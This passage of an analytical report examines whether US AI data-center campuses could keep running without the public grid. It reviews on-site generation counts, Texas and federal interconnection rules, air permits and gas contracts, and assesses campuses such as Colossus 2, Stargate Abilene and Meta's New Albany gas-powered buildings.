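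Fermi America's Project Matador in Texas, planned at up to 17 GW, is the best-known example. The company's website described the project as under construction, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reported in June that satellite images had shown no noticeable activity for months. Fermi couldn't raise the money because it had no tenant. Joule's 12 GW project in Utah and the 4.5 GW Homer City project in Pennsylvania also had no announced tenant at the time. At full size, these three projects would equal more than a third of the 90 GW in the June count.

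But a project that looks speculative can still attract a serious buyer. In June, Cleanview named GW Ranch in West Texas, along with Fermi's project, among a series of sites advertised as the world's largest off-grid data center. By August, Amazon had bought GW Ranch. Thomas (2026), in *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants*, reported permits for 35 turbines totaling up to 7.65 GW. Trackers cannot reliably identify such projects in advance. Martos told Down To Earth (*US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled*, 2026) that it was "nearly impossible" to guess which proposals had a real chance.

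It makes sense to be careful with any total that developers can add projects to at little cost, because much of the demand can disappear once they have to commit money. In 2025, the utility AEP Ohio introduced a tariff that makes new data centers pay for at least 85 percent of their requested capacity for 12 years. Its pipeline of requests then fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). Those requests were for grid power, and some developers may have switched to building their own plants, so on-site proposals wouldn't necessarily shrink by the same proportion.

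### Why these totals don't measure grid independence

These counts include power plants based on their location or intended customer, whether or not the data center has a grid connection, so none of them measures how much computing could run with the grid disconnected.

BloombergNEF's November report variously describes the same group of American plants as "on-site", "co-located" and "off-grid", and says developers intend many of them as bridge power. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that only a subset of the 59 sites in Cleanview's June count is meant to run large campuses mostly on its own power. Amazon's plant will start without a grid connection, but the company says the campus is "designed to transition to grid-connected service". A count of behind-the-meter plants would still include the plant after that change.

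The totals also exclude grid-supplied campuses that could run for a day or two on backup power, and they count the full capacity of plants too small to supply their campus's normal load.

Cleanview's October tracker improves on the earlier counts by listing firm output where a developer or permit discloses it, which helps show whether a plant is large enough for its campus. The details Cleanview said it would list for each plant don't include whether the campus has a grid connection.

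Thomas wrote in June that the 90 GW represented more than 25 percent of all planned American data center capacity. Even if developers built everything, this wouldn't mean that a quarter of the country's future computing would run off-grid, because the 90 GW is nameplate capacity, which is more than the load it would serve. At the ratio of plant to load in Pandey and colleagues' 200 MW example, it would serve about 63 GW. If Thomas's total for planned data centers is in facility power, the on-site share falls to about 18 percent, before removing any plant that will later connect to the grid.

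## What do permits and grid-connection filings prove?

Public records can more easily show that a campus depends on the grid than that it doesn't. A contract to draw 1,000 MW from a utility is good evidence that the operator plans to use the grid. No agency certifies a campus as independent, so evidence that it could run without the grid has to come from several records read together, such as its import limit and its gas contract.

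### Requests to connect

A request to connect is weak evidence that a campus will be built. In Texas, ERCOT's queue of large users, most of them data centers, grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025). By August 2026 it had reached 474 GW in more than 1,800 projects, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. That is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met.

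Of the 445.8 GW in the queue in April, 321 GW had no studies on file with ERCOT, and only 5.9 GW had connected and was drawing power, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

In June, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a process called Batch Zero to sort these projects. ERCOT used to study each project separately, but will now study qualifying projects of 75 MW or more together to work out how much load each part of the network can carry and what new lines it needs. In September, ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects (66.4 GW) in the top tier and 158 (127.9 GW) in a second tier, according to National Law Review. It excluded 373 projects (302.2 GW).

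Even a top-tier project doesn't have a connection yet. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers in the queue. ERCOT paused the study and its approvals to energize data centers of 75 MW or more. As of November 28, there was no public sign that the pause on connections had ended. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due on December 10, and the final transmission plan for Batch Zero isn't due until fall 2027.

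A developer's request for a grid connection is itself evidence about whether a campus will be independent. A campus that advertises itself as off-grid but has a place in the queue is probably using its plant as bridge power until it can connect to the grid. Liberty Energy, for example, told investors in July that a planned 2 GW campus in West Texas would start behind the meter, would likely be part of Batch Zero and could connect to the grid in 2028, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

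The lack of a request is harder to interpret. Sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process (ERCOT, 2026), so an off-grid campus and one whose developer hasn't applied yet would both be missing from the queue. Enverus, an energy data company, identified 23 Texas projects, totaling about 12 GW, that had bypassed the queue by using their own generation. These are good candidates for off-grid sites, but their developers could still apply for a connection when the next batch opens in summer 2027.

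According to Troutman, Texas's Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law on large electricity users, also requires a data center of 75 MW or more to tell ERCOT if its backup generators could serve at least half its demand. A data center that reports this could still lack power for up to half its load in an outage.

### Agreements with the utility

A signed service agreement is stronger evidence because the customer usually has to commit money. The utility AEP Texas had 41 GW of contracted new load through 2030 as of its first-quarter results, according to Data Center Frontier. Its customers must show that they control the site and can pay for it, and must fund construction up front. They must also disclose where they plan to get power and whether they have overlapping requests elsewhere, which should help the utility spot duplicate projects.

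The agreement is weaker evidence of when the power will arrive, because utilities often postpone connections. A campus could still be running entirely on its own engines well after the agreed date.

The most useful number in the agreement is the contracted peak demand. If it equals the campus's full load, the operator could run everything from the grid, and the agreement doesn't show whether the on-site plant could also carry the full load. If it is much smaller, the operator must supply the rest on site or run fewer chips.

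This number may become more reliable in Texas. In November, the commission's staff proposed a standard contract that would base a customer's minimum bill on its contracted peak and let ERCOT reallocate the customer's capacity in some circumstances. Developers would have less reason to contract for more than they need. But the commission has also eased its requirements. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a proposed nonrefundable connection fee in September and gave developers longer to meet their deadlines.

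### How Texas nets a site's own power against its load

Under ERCOT's rules, a private use network is a way of connecting to the public grid, despite its name. The campus and its generators share one connection point, where ERCOT meters only the difference between what the generators produce and what the campus uses. If both are 1,000 MW, the meter reads zero, but the connection is still live, and the campus may be able to draw on it if the generators fail.

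There may be little paperwork to examine. Mondaq's *Texas and ERCOT* explains that one entity must own or control both the plant and the data center, but it only has to notify ERCOT and have ownership verified, without extensive regulatory proceedings. RTO Insider describes netting as a billing rule that depends on the site's layout, including whether the plant and the load share a switchyard.

Billing can also make a campus look more independent than it is. Texas sets each year's transmission charges from a customer's net consumption in four 15-minute intervals between June and September. Moorty's *Co-Located Load Generation in ERCOT* puts the possible saving at more than $50,000 per megawatt per year. A 1,000 MW campus could therefore save over $50 million by covering its load with its own plant during those intervals, even if it bought grid power for most of the year. Zero net consumption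 at the summer peak shows that the plant can match the load briefly while connected, but doesn't prove that it could do so for months while disconnected.

The withdrawal-limited version of this network, which the commission approved with Batch Zero, is much more informative. ERCOT limits how much power the site may draw from the grid, and the campus can run as much load as that limit plus its available generation, if the system remains stable. With a 100 MW limit and 300 MW of working engines, it could run 400 MW, and it would need another 600 MW of engines to reach 1,000 MW. A campus running well above its limit must therefore have working generation on site.

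Another new Texas category, the provisional controllable load resource, is easy to confuse with this one because it also reduces demand on the grid, but it doesn't require on-site generation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give the example of a 150 MW load that ERCOT could turn down to 100 MW when transmission lines are short of capacity. A site without its own power would have to do less computing during such a reduction.

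### Freestone and the 30-minute rule

Texas has stricter rules for data centers that use a power plant already serving the grid. If the plant was a registered stand-alone generator by September 1, 2025, its owner must notify ERCOT before pairing it with a new load of 75 MW or more. ERCOT then has 120 days to study the effects, and the commission has 60 days after that to decide (Texas Register, 2026).

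The commission approved one such arrangement in May 2026, between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026) confirms that the arrangement is subject to the 30-minute condition described earlier, under which ERCOT can take the plant's full output and the data center must then cut its load or use backup power.

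The table assumes that both the plant and the data center are running at full capacity when the event begins.

| Situation | Plant's output to the data center | Plant's output to the grid | Effect on the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 760 MW | 339 MW | Runs normally |
| The grid connection opens | Up to 760 MW | None | Can run if the plant stays stable on its own |
| ERCOT claims the plant's output | None | 1,099 MW | Must use backup power or shut down |

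The plant is large enough to power the data center in the second case, with 339 MW to spare. In the third case its size doesn't help, because ERCOT has claimed all of its capacity. ERCOT can give the instruction as soon as it expects trouble. It first sends a notice to prepare, then the instruction, and later a notice that normal operation can resume.

If the grid then failed and the connection opened, the plant could no longer deliver power to the grid and might be able to supply the data center again. By then the data center would already be on backup power or switched off. The approval doesn't prove that the data center has enough backup power, because it could also meet the condition by cutting consumption.

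The 760 MW is also the full planned size. In February, the developer CyrusOne signed for 380 MW and entered an exclusive agreement for a second 380 MW phase, according to POWER's *Constellation, CyrusOne Announce Deal for Texas Data Center* (2026).

Approval to pair a data center with a power plant doesn't mean the plant can meet its demand. In Armstrong County, the commission let a 265 MW data center share a connection with a 265.5 MW wind farm in April, then approved a second, 260 MW data center behind the same wind farm in July. Even in a strong wind, the farm could supply only about half the combined load.

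The developers argued that the second data center shouldn't have to shut down too, since the first already had to cut as much load as the wind farm could produce. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) explains why the commission disagreed. If only the first data center shut down, the second would use the wind power and little or none would reach the grid. Both must therefore be able to cut their combined 525 MW of load within 30 minutes. The developers also warned that rapid shutdowns could damage servers and lose data, but the commission treated this as a commercial risk they had chosen to take.

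ERCOT and the commission's staff have recommended a similar 30-minute cutoff for Amazon's proposed data center beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, according to Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter*. The commission has until December 12 to decide.

New plants don't go through this review, so a campus that builds its own generation avoids this claim on its output. But if the campus is connected to the grid, Senate Bill 6 may still require it to cut its load or use its backup generators in an emergency. White & Case suggests that the 30-minute rule could encourage some developers to build longer-lasting storage or leave the grid entirely.

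### Federal rules and PJM

FERC regulates PJM, though not the Texas market, and is changing how on-site generation counts there. PJM's older netting rules let a customer subtract its own generation from its load. In December 2025, FERC found that these rules were no longer reasonable for large loads because they could shift costs to other customers and make it harder to plan for enough supply, as Willkie's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026) explains.

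FERC told PJM to offer several kinds of transmission service for a data center beside a power plant. Ordinary network service makes grid power available for the full load, and the customer can take an interruptible version while it waits for upgrades. Firm contract demand lets the customer reserve a set amount of grid power, while non-firm contract demand gives it more limited access that PJM can interrupt.

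A customer's choice among these service options would be good evidence of how much it expects to rely on its own plant. A 1,000 MW campus that reserved only 100 MW of firm service would be in much the same position as a Texas campus with a 100 MW withdrawal limit. A campus with network service for its full load could have an equally large plant, but the service record wouldn't show it.

These records mostly don't exist yet. PJM filed detailed terms for the new services on November 16, 2026, and asked for them to take effect on March 16, 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The filing also proposes a single 12-month study for large loads and new power plants, and a registry of loads of 50 MW or more. The registry could eventually make it easier to find campuses that grid planners can't see because the power is generated on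 site.

PJM can't yet curtail large loads as broadly as it wanted to. In October, FERC rejected most of its plan to curtail those without matching new generation, because the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

The other grid operators that FERC regulates have also filed proposals, in response to its June orders. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the proposals use similar tools but differ on costs, curtailment and whether a project must bring its own power. The same label may therefore describe different levels of dependence on the grid in two regions.

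### Air permits

An air permit can show how much a power plant may run, as well as what equipment it will contain.

Regulators start with a plant's potential to emit, the pollution it would release if it ran at full output all year. For most gas plants on data center sites, potential emissions of 250 tons a year of any one pollutant trigger a full federal review, which can add years. Many developers avoid the review by accepting a legal cap on operating hours or fuel. The cap can show whether they have permission to use the plant as the site's main power supply.

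Holbrook and colleagues give an example with engines that emit 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. Running 250 MW of them all year would release about 241 tons, just under the 250-ton limit. A 1,000 MW plant with the same engines would reach 250 tons after about 2,270 hours at full output, or 95 days. If its developer accepted a 250-ton cap, the plant could cover a long outage but couldn't legally be the campus's only supply all year. A regulator might relax the cap in an emergency, but a developer can't count on that.

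Some plants run without a permit. Federal rules exempt portable engines that stay on a site for less than 12 months, and Mississippi used a state rule to let the turbines serving Colossus 2 run for up to a year without an air permit, a decision now being challenged in federal court. In Texas, the environmental regulator stopped issuing permits for data centers between September 21 and mid-November this year, so a project without a permit from that period may just have had its application delayed.

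A developer can also get a permit without having much of a project. Holbrook and colleagues found a Texas filing for a 560 MW fuel-cell plant whose developer paid a $900 fee. The state received the application on December 19, 2025, and authorized it 26 days later, on January 14, 2026.

The state could approve the plant quickly because it qualified for a standard permit, which confirms that the equipment fits emission limits the state has already written. Fuel cells generate electricity without burning gas in a flame, so they emit far less nitrogen oxide than engines or turbines do. The state did not need to check whether the developer had a tenant, money, fuel cells or gas.

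The permit fee came to about $1.60 per megawatt. By comparison, Enverus puts the security requirement for Batch Zero at $50,000 per megawatt, or $28 million for 560 MW of load. Holbrook and colleagues don't treat a permit alone as a sign that a project will go ahead, which seems right when the fee is so small.

### Gas contracts and pipelines

Gas records cost more to obtain, and they are directly relevant to whether a site could run for long without the grid. A firm transport contract reserves pipeline capacity for up to a set quantity of gas per day between named points. An interruptible contract lets the pipeline company cut deliveries when capacity is short, so a plant with no other contract might lose its gas supply on the coldest days.

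We can also check a plant's size against its gas contract. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has about 750 MW of engines on order and a pending permit for 5,230 MW. Its contract with the pipeline company Energy Transfer is for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, which is enough for the engines on order. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that the full permitted fleet would need about seven times as much, just over a billion cubic feet a day.

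An estimate of how much computing could run for months without the grid should include only the 750 MW with a known fuel supply, unless the developer signs another gas contract.

A new gas pipeline near a new data center doesn't prove that the data center will generate its own power, because the gas may be going to a utility. Energy Transfer is building a pipeline in Louisiana that can carry a billion cubic feet a day, and its gas will be used to generate power for Meta's Hyperion campus. But the pipeline's customer is the utility Entergy, whose plants will supply the campus over the grid.

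Applications for pipelines within Texas go to the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, and those for interstate pipelines go to FERC. The developer Crusoe itself applied to the Railroad Commission for a line to the power plant at Abilene. Either filing is better evidence of a gas supply than a pipeline that passes nearby, though construction can still run late.

### Siting approvals and off-grid laws

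Some states require a separate siting approval for a power plant. The approval ties the project to a specific site but doesn't prove that the data center will leave the grid. In Hilliard, Ohio, the utility AEP Ohio needed both state siting approval and an air permit for a 72.9 MW fuel-cell installation at an Amazon data center. Because the installation is the utility's project, it isn't evidence that Amazon wants to disconnect.

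Laws that define off-grid supply can provide better evidence. New Hampshire adopted a law in late 2025 that lets companies generate, transmit and sell electricity without regulatory oversight if their facilities have no link to the grid, according to Troutman. A company that relies on this exemption has a legal reason to stay disconnected. Senator Cotton's bill, which isn't law, would create a similar incentive nationally and also exempt off-grid data centers from the country's grid reliability standards.

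Texas's connection process has no comparable test. ERCOT notes that islanded sites may still have to register with the state commission. Registration could help confirm that a site exists and generates its own power, but a claim that it has no grid connection would still need checking against the utility's records.

### Satellite images of substations

A campus that draws hundreds of megawatts from the grid needs high-voltage lines and a substation, which are large enough to see from above. If images show no line reaching a working campus, that is fairly strong evidence that it runs on local power. The images need to be recent, because a utility may finish the line after the data center opens.

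A substation is weaker evidence of a grid connection, because off-grid plants also need transformers and switchgear to collect power from their generators and deliver it to the buildings. From above, this equipment can resemble a grid substation. Tracing the power lines can help show whether they end at the campus's own plant or continue to the public network.

Even a clear satellite image of a grid connection doesn't show how the campus uses it. A closed breaker looks much like an open one, and an export-only site can have the same lines as one that imports all its power. Images are most useful for confirming that equipment listed in a permit or contract has arrived.

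### A checklist for classifying a campus

1. Check for a working grid connection, including one through a neighboring power plant. If there is none, the campus is off-grid for now. If it also has a pending request or a service agreement, classify its plant as bridge power.
2. If the campus is connected, compare its import limit with its normal load. Any load above the limit has to run on local power.
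3. Compare the firm output of the installed generators with the facility power of the campus. If the output is lower, the plant is only a supplement. If it is high enough, the campus may be islandable, but look for evidence that it can disconnect and keep running.
4. Check the permitted operating hours and the firm gas supply. Sustained independence needs enough of both for months at normal load. Standby generators with stored fuel support only short-term independence.
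5. Find out whether a grid operator can claim the plant's output. If it can, count the campus as independent during a regional shortage only if it has separate backup for its full load.
6. If the records leave one of these points open, exclude the campus from a low estimate of independent computing and include it in a high one.

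## Which AI campuses running today could do without the grid?

Of the five largest AI campuses running at the end of November 2026, only Colossus 2 near Memphis could run at its full normal load for months without the public grid. Some of Meta's buildings in New Albany, Ohio, and a Vantage data center in Sterling, Virginia, could do the same on a smaller scale. The other large campuses get most or all of their electricity from the grid and would need backup power in an outage.

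Peak loads in the table are facility power, which is IT power multiplied by Epoch AI's ratio of 1.4, or 1.2 for Amazon. The loads for Meta and Microsoft are ranges because either ratio could apply. The on-site plant column leaves out emergency diesel generators.

| Campus | Peak load (MW) | On-site plant (MW) | Grid connection | Role of the plant | Hours or days without the grid? | Months without the grid? |
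|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,740 | 1,775 in July | None known | Only supply | Yes | Yes, if courts let the turbines run |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | About 300 | 198, plus batteries | 300 MW | Backup | About four hours | No, two thirds of the load at most |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,150 | 360 | At least 790 MW | Backup | Not on the turbines alone | No, less than a third of the load |
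| Meta New Albany, gas-powered buildings | Up to 400 | 400 | None | Only supply | Yes | Yes, by design |
| Meta New Albany, other buildings | 410–550 | None known | Yes, size unknown | – | Depends on backup | No |
| Vantage, Sterling, Virginia | Under 132 | 132 | None in June | Bridge | Yes | Yes |
| EdgeConneX, New Albany | Unknown | 120, start unconfirmed | None | Only supply | If running | If running |
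| Stargate Frontier, Texas | Start unconfirmed | 2,582 permitted | None known | Only supply | Not yet shown | Not yet shown |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,240 | None known | Full load | – | Depends on backup | No |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 760–890 | None known | Full load | – | Unlikely | No |
| Google Pryor, Oklahoma | Unknown | None known | Probably full load | – | Depends on backup | No |

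### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm SpaceX formed after buying Elon Musk's xAI earlier this year. The data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of an old Duke Energy power station.

Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* found that Colossus 2 had no utility power in May 2026. A year earlier, the city utility was studying connections of 260 MW to 1.1 GW, but xAI hadn't submitted a final request. In June, measuredai also reported in *xAI's Colossus Cluster* that only the older Colossus 1 drew firm power from the grid.

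The Southaven site still has high-voltage lines to a nearby gas plant of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal utility, but they don't prove that the campus can draw on the grid. In May, the company behind the campus told a court that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. It had a reason to make a shutdown sound damaging, but its claim fits the other evidence.

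The plant grew so quickly this year that public counts of its turbines soon went out of date. In April, the civil rights group NAACP filed a lawsuit about 27 turbines, whose combined capacity it put at 495 MW or more. Cleanview counted about 59 turbines in satellite images from mid-May and estimated their capacity at about 1,300 MW. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that state regulators had counted 69 turbines by July, when the plant's capacity was about 1,775 MW.

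Ten extra turbines probably don't explain the whole 475 MW increase between May and July. The TM2500, a mobile turbine the company uses widely, produces 35 MW, so ten of them would add only 350 MW. Either some of the new machines were larger or Cleanview's May estimate was too low.

The turbines seem to have kept up with the computing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated that in June the campus had enough generation for about 900 MW of IT power and enough cooling for about 850 MW. Both are close to Epoch AI's final estimate of 946 MW, which is based on the company's own figures.

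By late November, Epoch AI's estimate had risen to 1,246 MW of IT power, or about 1,740 MW with cooling and losses. If the plant still had 1,775 MW of turbines, it would have only about 35 MW to spare at that peak. But at the usual average draw of 60 to 80 percent of peak, the campus would need about 1,050 to 1,400 MW, leaving at least 375 MW of turbines to cover repairs and failures.

The campus also has batteries to help the turbines follow sudden changes in load. SpaceX told investors that in 2026 it had deployed the first gigawatt-scale installation of Tesla's Megapack batteries, paired with gas turbines, according to ekavc's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*.

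Colossus 2 has already run for months without the grid, which is the best evidence that it could do so again. Epoch AI believes the first group of chips started up around October 2025, once the turbines were ready, so gas has been reaching the plant for more than a year. For most of that time, though, the load was much smaller than it is now.

### The Southaven permit and lawsuit

A court could order Colossus 2's turbines shut off, even though a grid operator couldn't cut the site's power. Mississippi exempts the turbines from permitting for one year, treating them as mobile because they sit on trailers. On October 30, a federal judge held that they are not mobile sources under the state's clean air plan and let the NAACP's lawsuit proceed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The judge hadn't yet decided whether to order the turbines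 off during the case.

The U.S. Justice Department also tried to get the case dismissed. Gaffney reports that it argued a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court denied that motion too.

The turbines in the NAACP's complaint arrived between August and mid-December 2025, so any that have stayed in place have reached the exemption's one-year limit or will reach it this month.

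In March, Mississippi approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines with a total capacity of about 1.2 GW. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, appealed the permit in April, and none of the turbines had arrived by mid-May. All 41 together would cover only about 70 percent of the campus's current peak load. To run every chip at full power, the company would also need some of the temporary turbines, a grid connection, or some of the larger turbines (1.9 GW in total) it has ordered from the Korean manufacturer Doosan.

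Colossus 2 still counts as independent, because the lawsuit is a risk that would apply whether or not the grid was working.

### Who uses the Colossus sites

SpaceXAI trains its Grok models at Colossus 2 but shares the campus with other companies. Anthropic rents capacity at both Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month. The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, also uses Colossus 2. Reflection AI, a startup that develops open models, agreed to rent Nvidia GB300 chips at Colossus from July, according to Clubic's *SpaceX : l’IA « Colossus » au cœur d’un data center géant* (2026).

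Several AI developers would therefore keep some of their computing if the grid failed, but the list could change within a few months.

### Colossus 1

Colossus 1 opened in September 2024 on mobile gas generators and has since moved to the grid. The city utility was supplying 150 MW by May 2025, and the company had asked for another 150 MW. Cleanview believes, from satellite images, that the second substation is finished, which would bring the grid supply to 300 MW.

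The site had 35 turbines at its peak, but the company has removed most of them. In May 2026, 12 remained, with a combined capacity of 198 MW. Anthropic now rents all of the site's computing capacity, which The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* puts at more than 300 MW.

If the grid were disconnected, the turbines could supply about two thirds of a 300 MW load, leaving a shortfall of 102 MW. Cleanview counted 119 Megapack batteries at the site and estimates that they can deliver about 120 MW, just enough to cover the shortfall.

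How long the batteries could cover the gap depends on how much energy they store. At Meta's planned site in Bowling Green, Ohio, 176 Megapacks hold 678 megawatt-hours, according to Thomas. If the Colossus 1 units are similar, they hold about 460 megawatt-hours when full and could cover the gap for about four and a half hours, or just under four with one turbine out of service. The actual time could be shorter, because batteries that smooth the load from minute to minute are rarely full.

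Colossus 1 therefore barely passes the short-term test. After a few hours, Anthropic would have to switch off at least a third of the computing there, unless the site has other generators.

### Stargate Abilene

Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, finished 360 MW of gas turbines there in January 2026. Oracle has described the gas plant as backup, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026), and Crusoe has said the campus draws mainly on the Texas grid. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a visit in 2025, "We're burning gas to run this data center."

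Altman's remark isn't strong evidence about the turbines, because the Texas grid also burns a lot of gas. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* suggests that the plant may have been the main power supply for early training runs and would become backup once the full grid connection was ready.

The campus has outgrown the turbines. Its estimated peak load is about 1,150 MW, so at least 790 MW has to come from the grid when every chip is running at full power. Even at 60 percent of that peak, the campus would draw about 690 MW, almost twice what the turbines can produce.

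Crusoe may add more turbines at Abilene. It has ordered 29 from GE Vernova, of a type already used there, with a combined capacity of nearly 1 GW, but hasn't said where they will go. If all of them went to Abilene, the plant would have about 1,180 MW, including 180 MW from the other turbines there. That is only 30 MW above the estimated peak load, so one broken turbine could leave the plant short of power.

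### Meta's two kinds of buildings in New Albany

In New Albany, Ohio, Meta runs some buildings on the grid and others entirely on gas. The pipeline company Williams built two gas plants for Meta, Socrates South and Socrates North, which can each supply 200 MW to neighboring Meta buildings. Some of the chips these plants power are in tents, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*.

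The first plant entered full service in the third quarter of 2026. In early November, Williams told investors the second would follow that week, according to MarketBeat's *What Williams Companies (WMB) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*.

The claim that these plants are off-grid has better support than most. measuredai reports in *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* that Ohio's siting approval for Socrates South rules out a connection to PJM and caps the plant's net output at 200 MW. Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)* finds that Socrates North won't have a grid connection either.

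Each plant has plenty of spare capacity. According to measuredai, the main generators at Socrates South have a nameplate capacity of about 307 MW. Cleanview puts each plant's output at up to 258 MW in the weather it was designed for. Each plant could lose its two largest turbines, which produce about 22 MW apiece, and still deliver 200 MW.

Each plant also has 45 battery containers and gets its gas through large pipelines. *Williams Corp*, by kilovar1959, lists eight small diesel generators for black start, so a plant that shut down should be able to restart without outside electricity.

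In theory, the buildings that Socrates powers can run for months without the grid, but they have a much shorter track record than Colossus 2. The first plant has been in full service for a few months, and the second for a few weeks at most.

The two plants can support about 290 to 330 MW of IT power, a little under half of the 676 MW that Epoch AI gives for Meta's Prometheus campus. This comparison assumes that Epoch AI's figure includes the buildings beside both plants. The rest of the campus depends on the grid, and the Socrates plants couldn't help much in an outage because their own buildings may need all of their permitted output.

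Meta has agreed to buy power from existing Vistra reactors in Ohio and Pennsylvania, but that power can reach New Albany only over the public grid, so the contracts don't make the other buildings more independent of it.

### Vantage in Sterling and EdgeConneX in New Albany

Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Sterling, Virginia, on eight gas turbines since September 2025. The local utility had said it would be many years before it could connect the site. In June 2026, the turbines ran around the clock and supplied all of the site's power, according to Cleanview. They are a temporary supply, because Vantage plans to connect the site to the grid eventually.

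The site passes both tests for now, but it's small. The turbines produce 16.5 MW each, or 132 MW together. With one turbine out of service, the plant could support about 82 MW of IT power, roughly a fifteenth of Colossus 2's. Cleanview doesn't name a tenant, so it's unclear how much of the computing is for AI.

EdgeConneX, a data center company, is building two off-grid gas plants at its New Albany campus. Cleanview's *EdgeConneX New Albany (PowerConneX)* reports that the first, rated at 120 MW, had 18 of its 32 piston engines in place in mid-May and was due to start by September. The second, rated at 216 MW, is due between October 2026 and March 2027.

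No one has publicly reported that either plant has started. The first could well be running by now, but a low estimate of the computing that could run without the grid should leave it out.

### Has Stargate Frontier started?

There is no good evidence that OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, also called Stargate Frontier, was running by late November. On September 10, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that it would start "imminently". They described it as off-grid, with more than 500 gas engines.

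Ten weeks later, Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* described construction as well underway but didn't report that the plant had started operating. It reported that VoltaGrid, the power company building the plant, had a new permit for 620 engines with a capacity of 2,582 MW. VoltaGrid's previous permit covered only 210 engines and 709 MW.

The earlier permit limits how much could have started this fall. If the full plant is meant to support the campus's planned 1.4 GW of IT power, 709 MW of engines would support a little under 400 MW of it. Frontier could have opened its first buildings without an announcement, but it couldn't legally have run near full size on those engines.

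Cleanview's home page lists about 600 MW of running piston engines, which is some indirect evidence that Frontier has started generating power. The Caterpillar engines at the Socrates plants account for about 60 MW, and EdgeConneX's first plant would account for another 140 MW if it were finished. That leaves about 400 MW at other sites, which could include Frontier because its Jenbacher engines are piston engines.

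But those engines could easily be at another site, such as the large, little-noticed plant that Cleanview mentioned in October. That plant may also be missing from the table above.

No public source describes a working grid connection at Frontier. If the campus has started, it is probably running off-grid.

### The large grid-supplied campuses

New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Pryor all appear to rely on the grid for their normal supply. SemiAnalysis wrote in December 2025 that every major AI cluster except Musk's ran on grid power, and described Microsoft's Georgia site as grid-connected. In Thomas's June count, the only data centers with their own power plants running were the two Colossus sites, Abilene and Sterling.

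New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, is the largest of the three. Its peak load is about 1,240 MW, and it has no known on-site power plant that could supply any of that load for months. Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2, so in a long grid outage Anthropic could lose one of its largest campuses while another kept running.

Fairwater Atlanta would probably stop sooner, because Microsoft built it without the usual backup generators.

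Google's campus in Pryor, Oklahoma, probably gets its power from the grid, but the evidence is thinner, mostly that no on-site plant has been reported. Holbrook and colleagues describe Google as historically the most reluctant of the large companies to use on-site gas, and the projects they list for it are in Texas and Wyoming. An air permit or a recent satellite image would be better evidence.

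## Will the campuses now being built stay off the grid?

Most probably won't stay off the grid. Of the planned campuses below that have a customer, only Monarch, in West Virginia, has firm plans to operate without a utility connection. The rest expect to connect later, already have a connection for part of their load, or haven't made their plans public. A campus that connects may still be able to run without the grid if its power plant stays on site and can carry the full load.

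The capacities in the table are nameplate. For Goodnight, Jade, Monarch, Joule and Matador, the progress column gives the position in June 2026.

| Campus | Planned on-site generation | Customer | Grid plans | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GW Ranch, Texas | Up to 7.65 GW | Amazon | Connect when possible | Land clearing in July |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.45 GW | OpenAI, through Oracle | Limited emergency backup, perhaps more | Buildings up, no permit for the power plant |
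| Goodnight, Texas | 933 MW | Google | Connected for part of the load | No public contract for the gas power |
| Project Jade, Wyoming | 2.7 GW | Probably Google | Not public | Under construction |
| Monarch, West Virginia | 2 GW in the first phase | Microsoft, through Nscale | None | Engines due from September |
| Meta El Paso, Texas | 366 MW | Meta | Connect after five years | Due in 2027 |
| Meta Bowling Green, Ohio | 350 MW | Meta | Probably connect later | Due in summer 2027 |
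| Joule, Utah | 12 GW, with 4 GW ordered | None | None | Buildings not ready until 2027 |
| Project Matador, Texas | Up to 17 GW | None | Not public | No visible activity for months |

### Off-grid until a connection arrives

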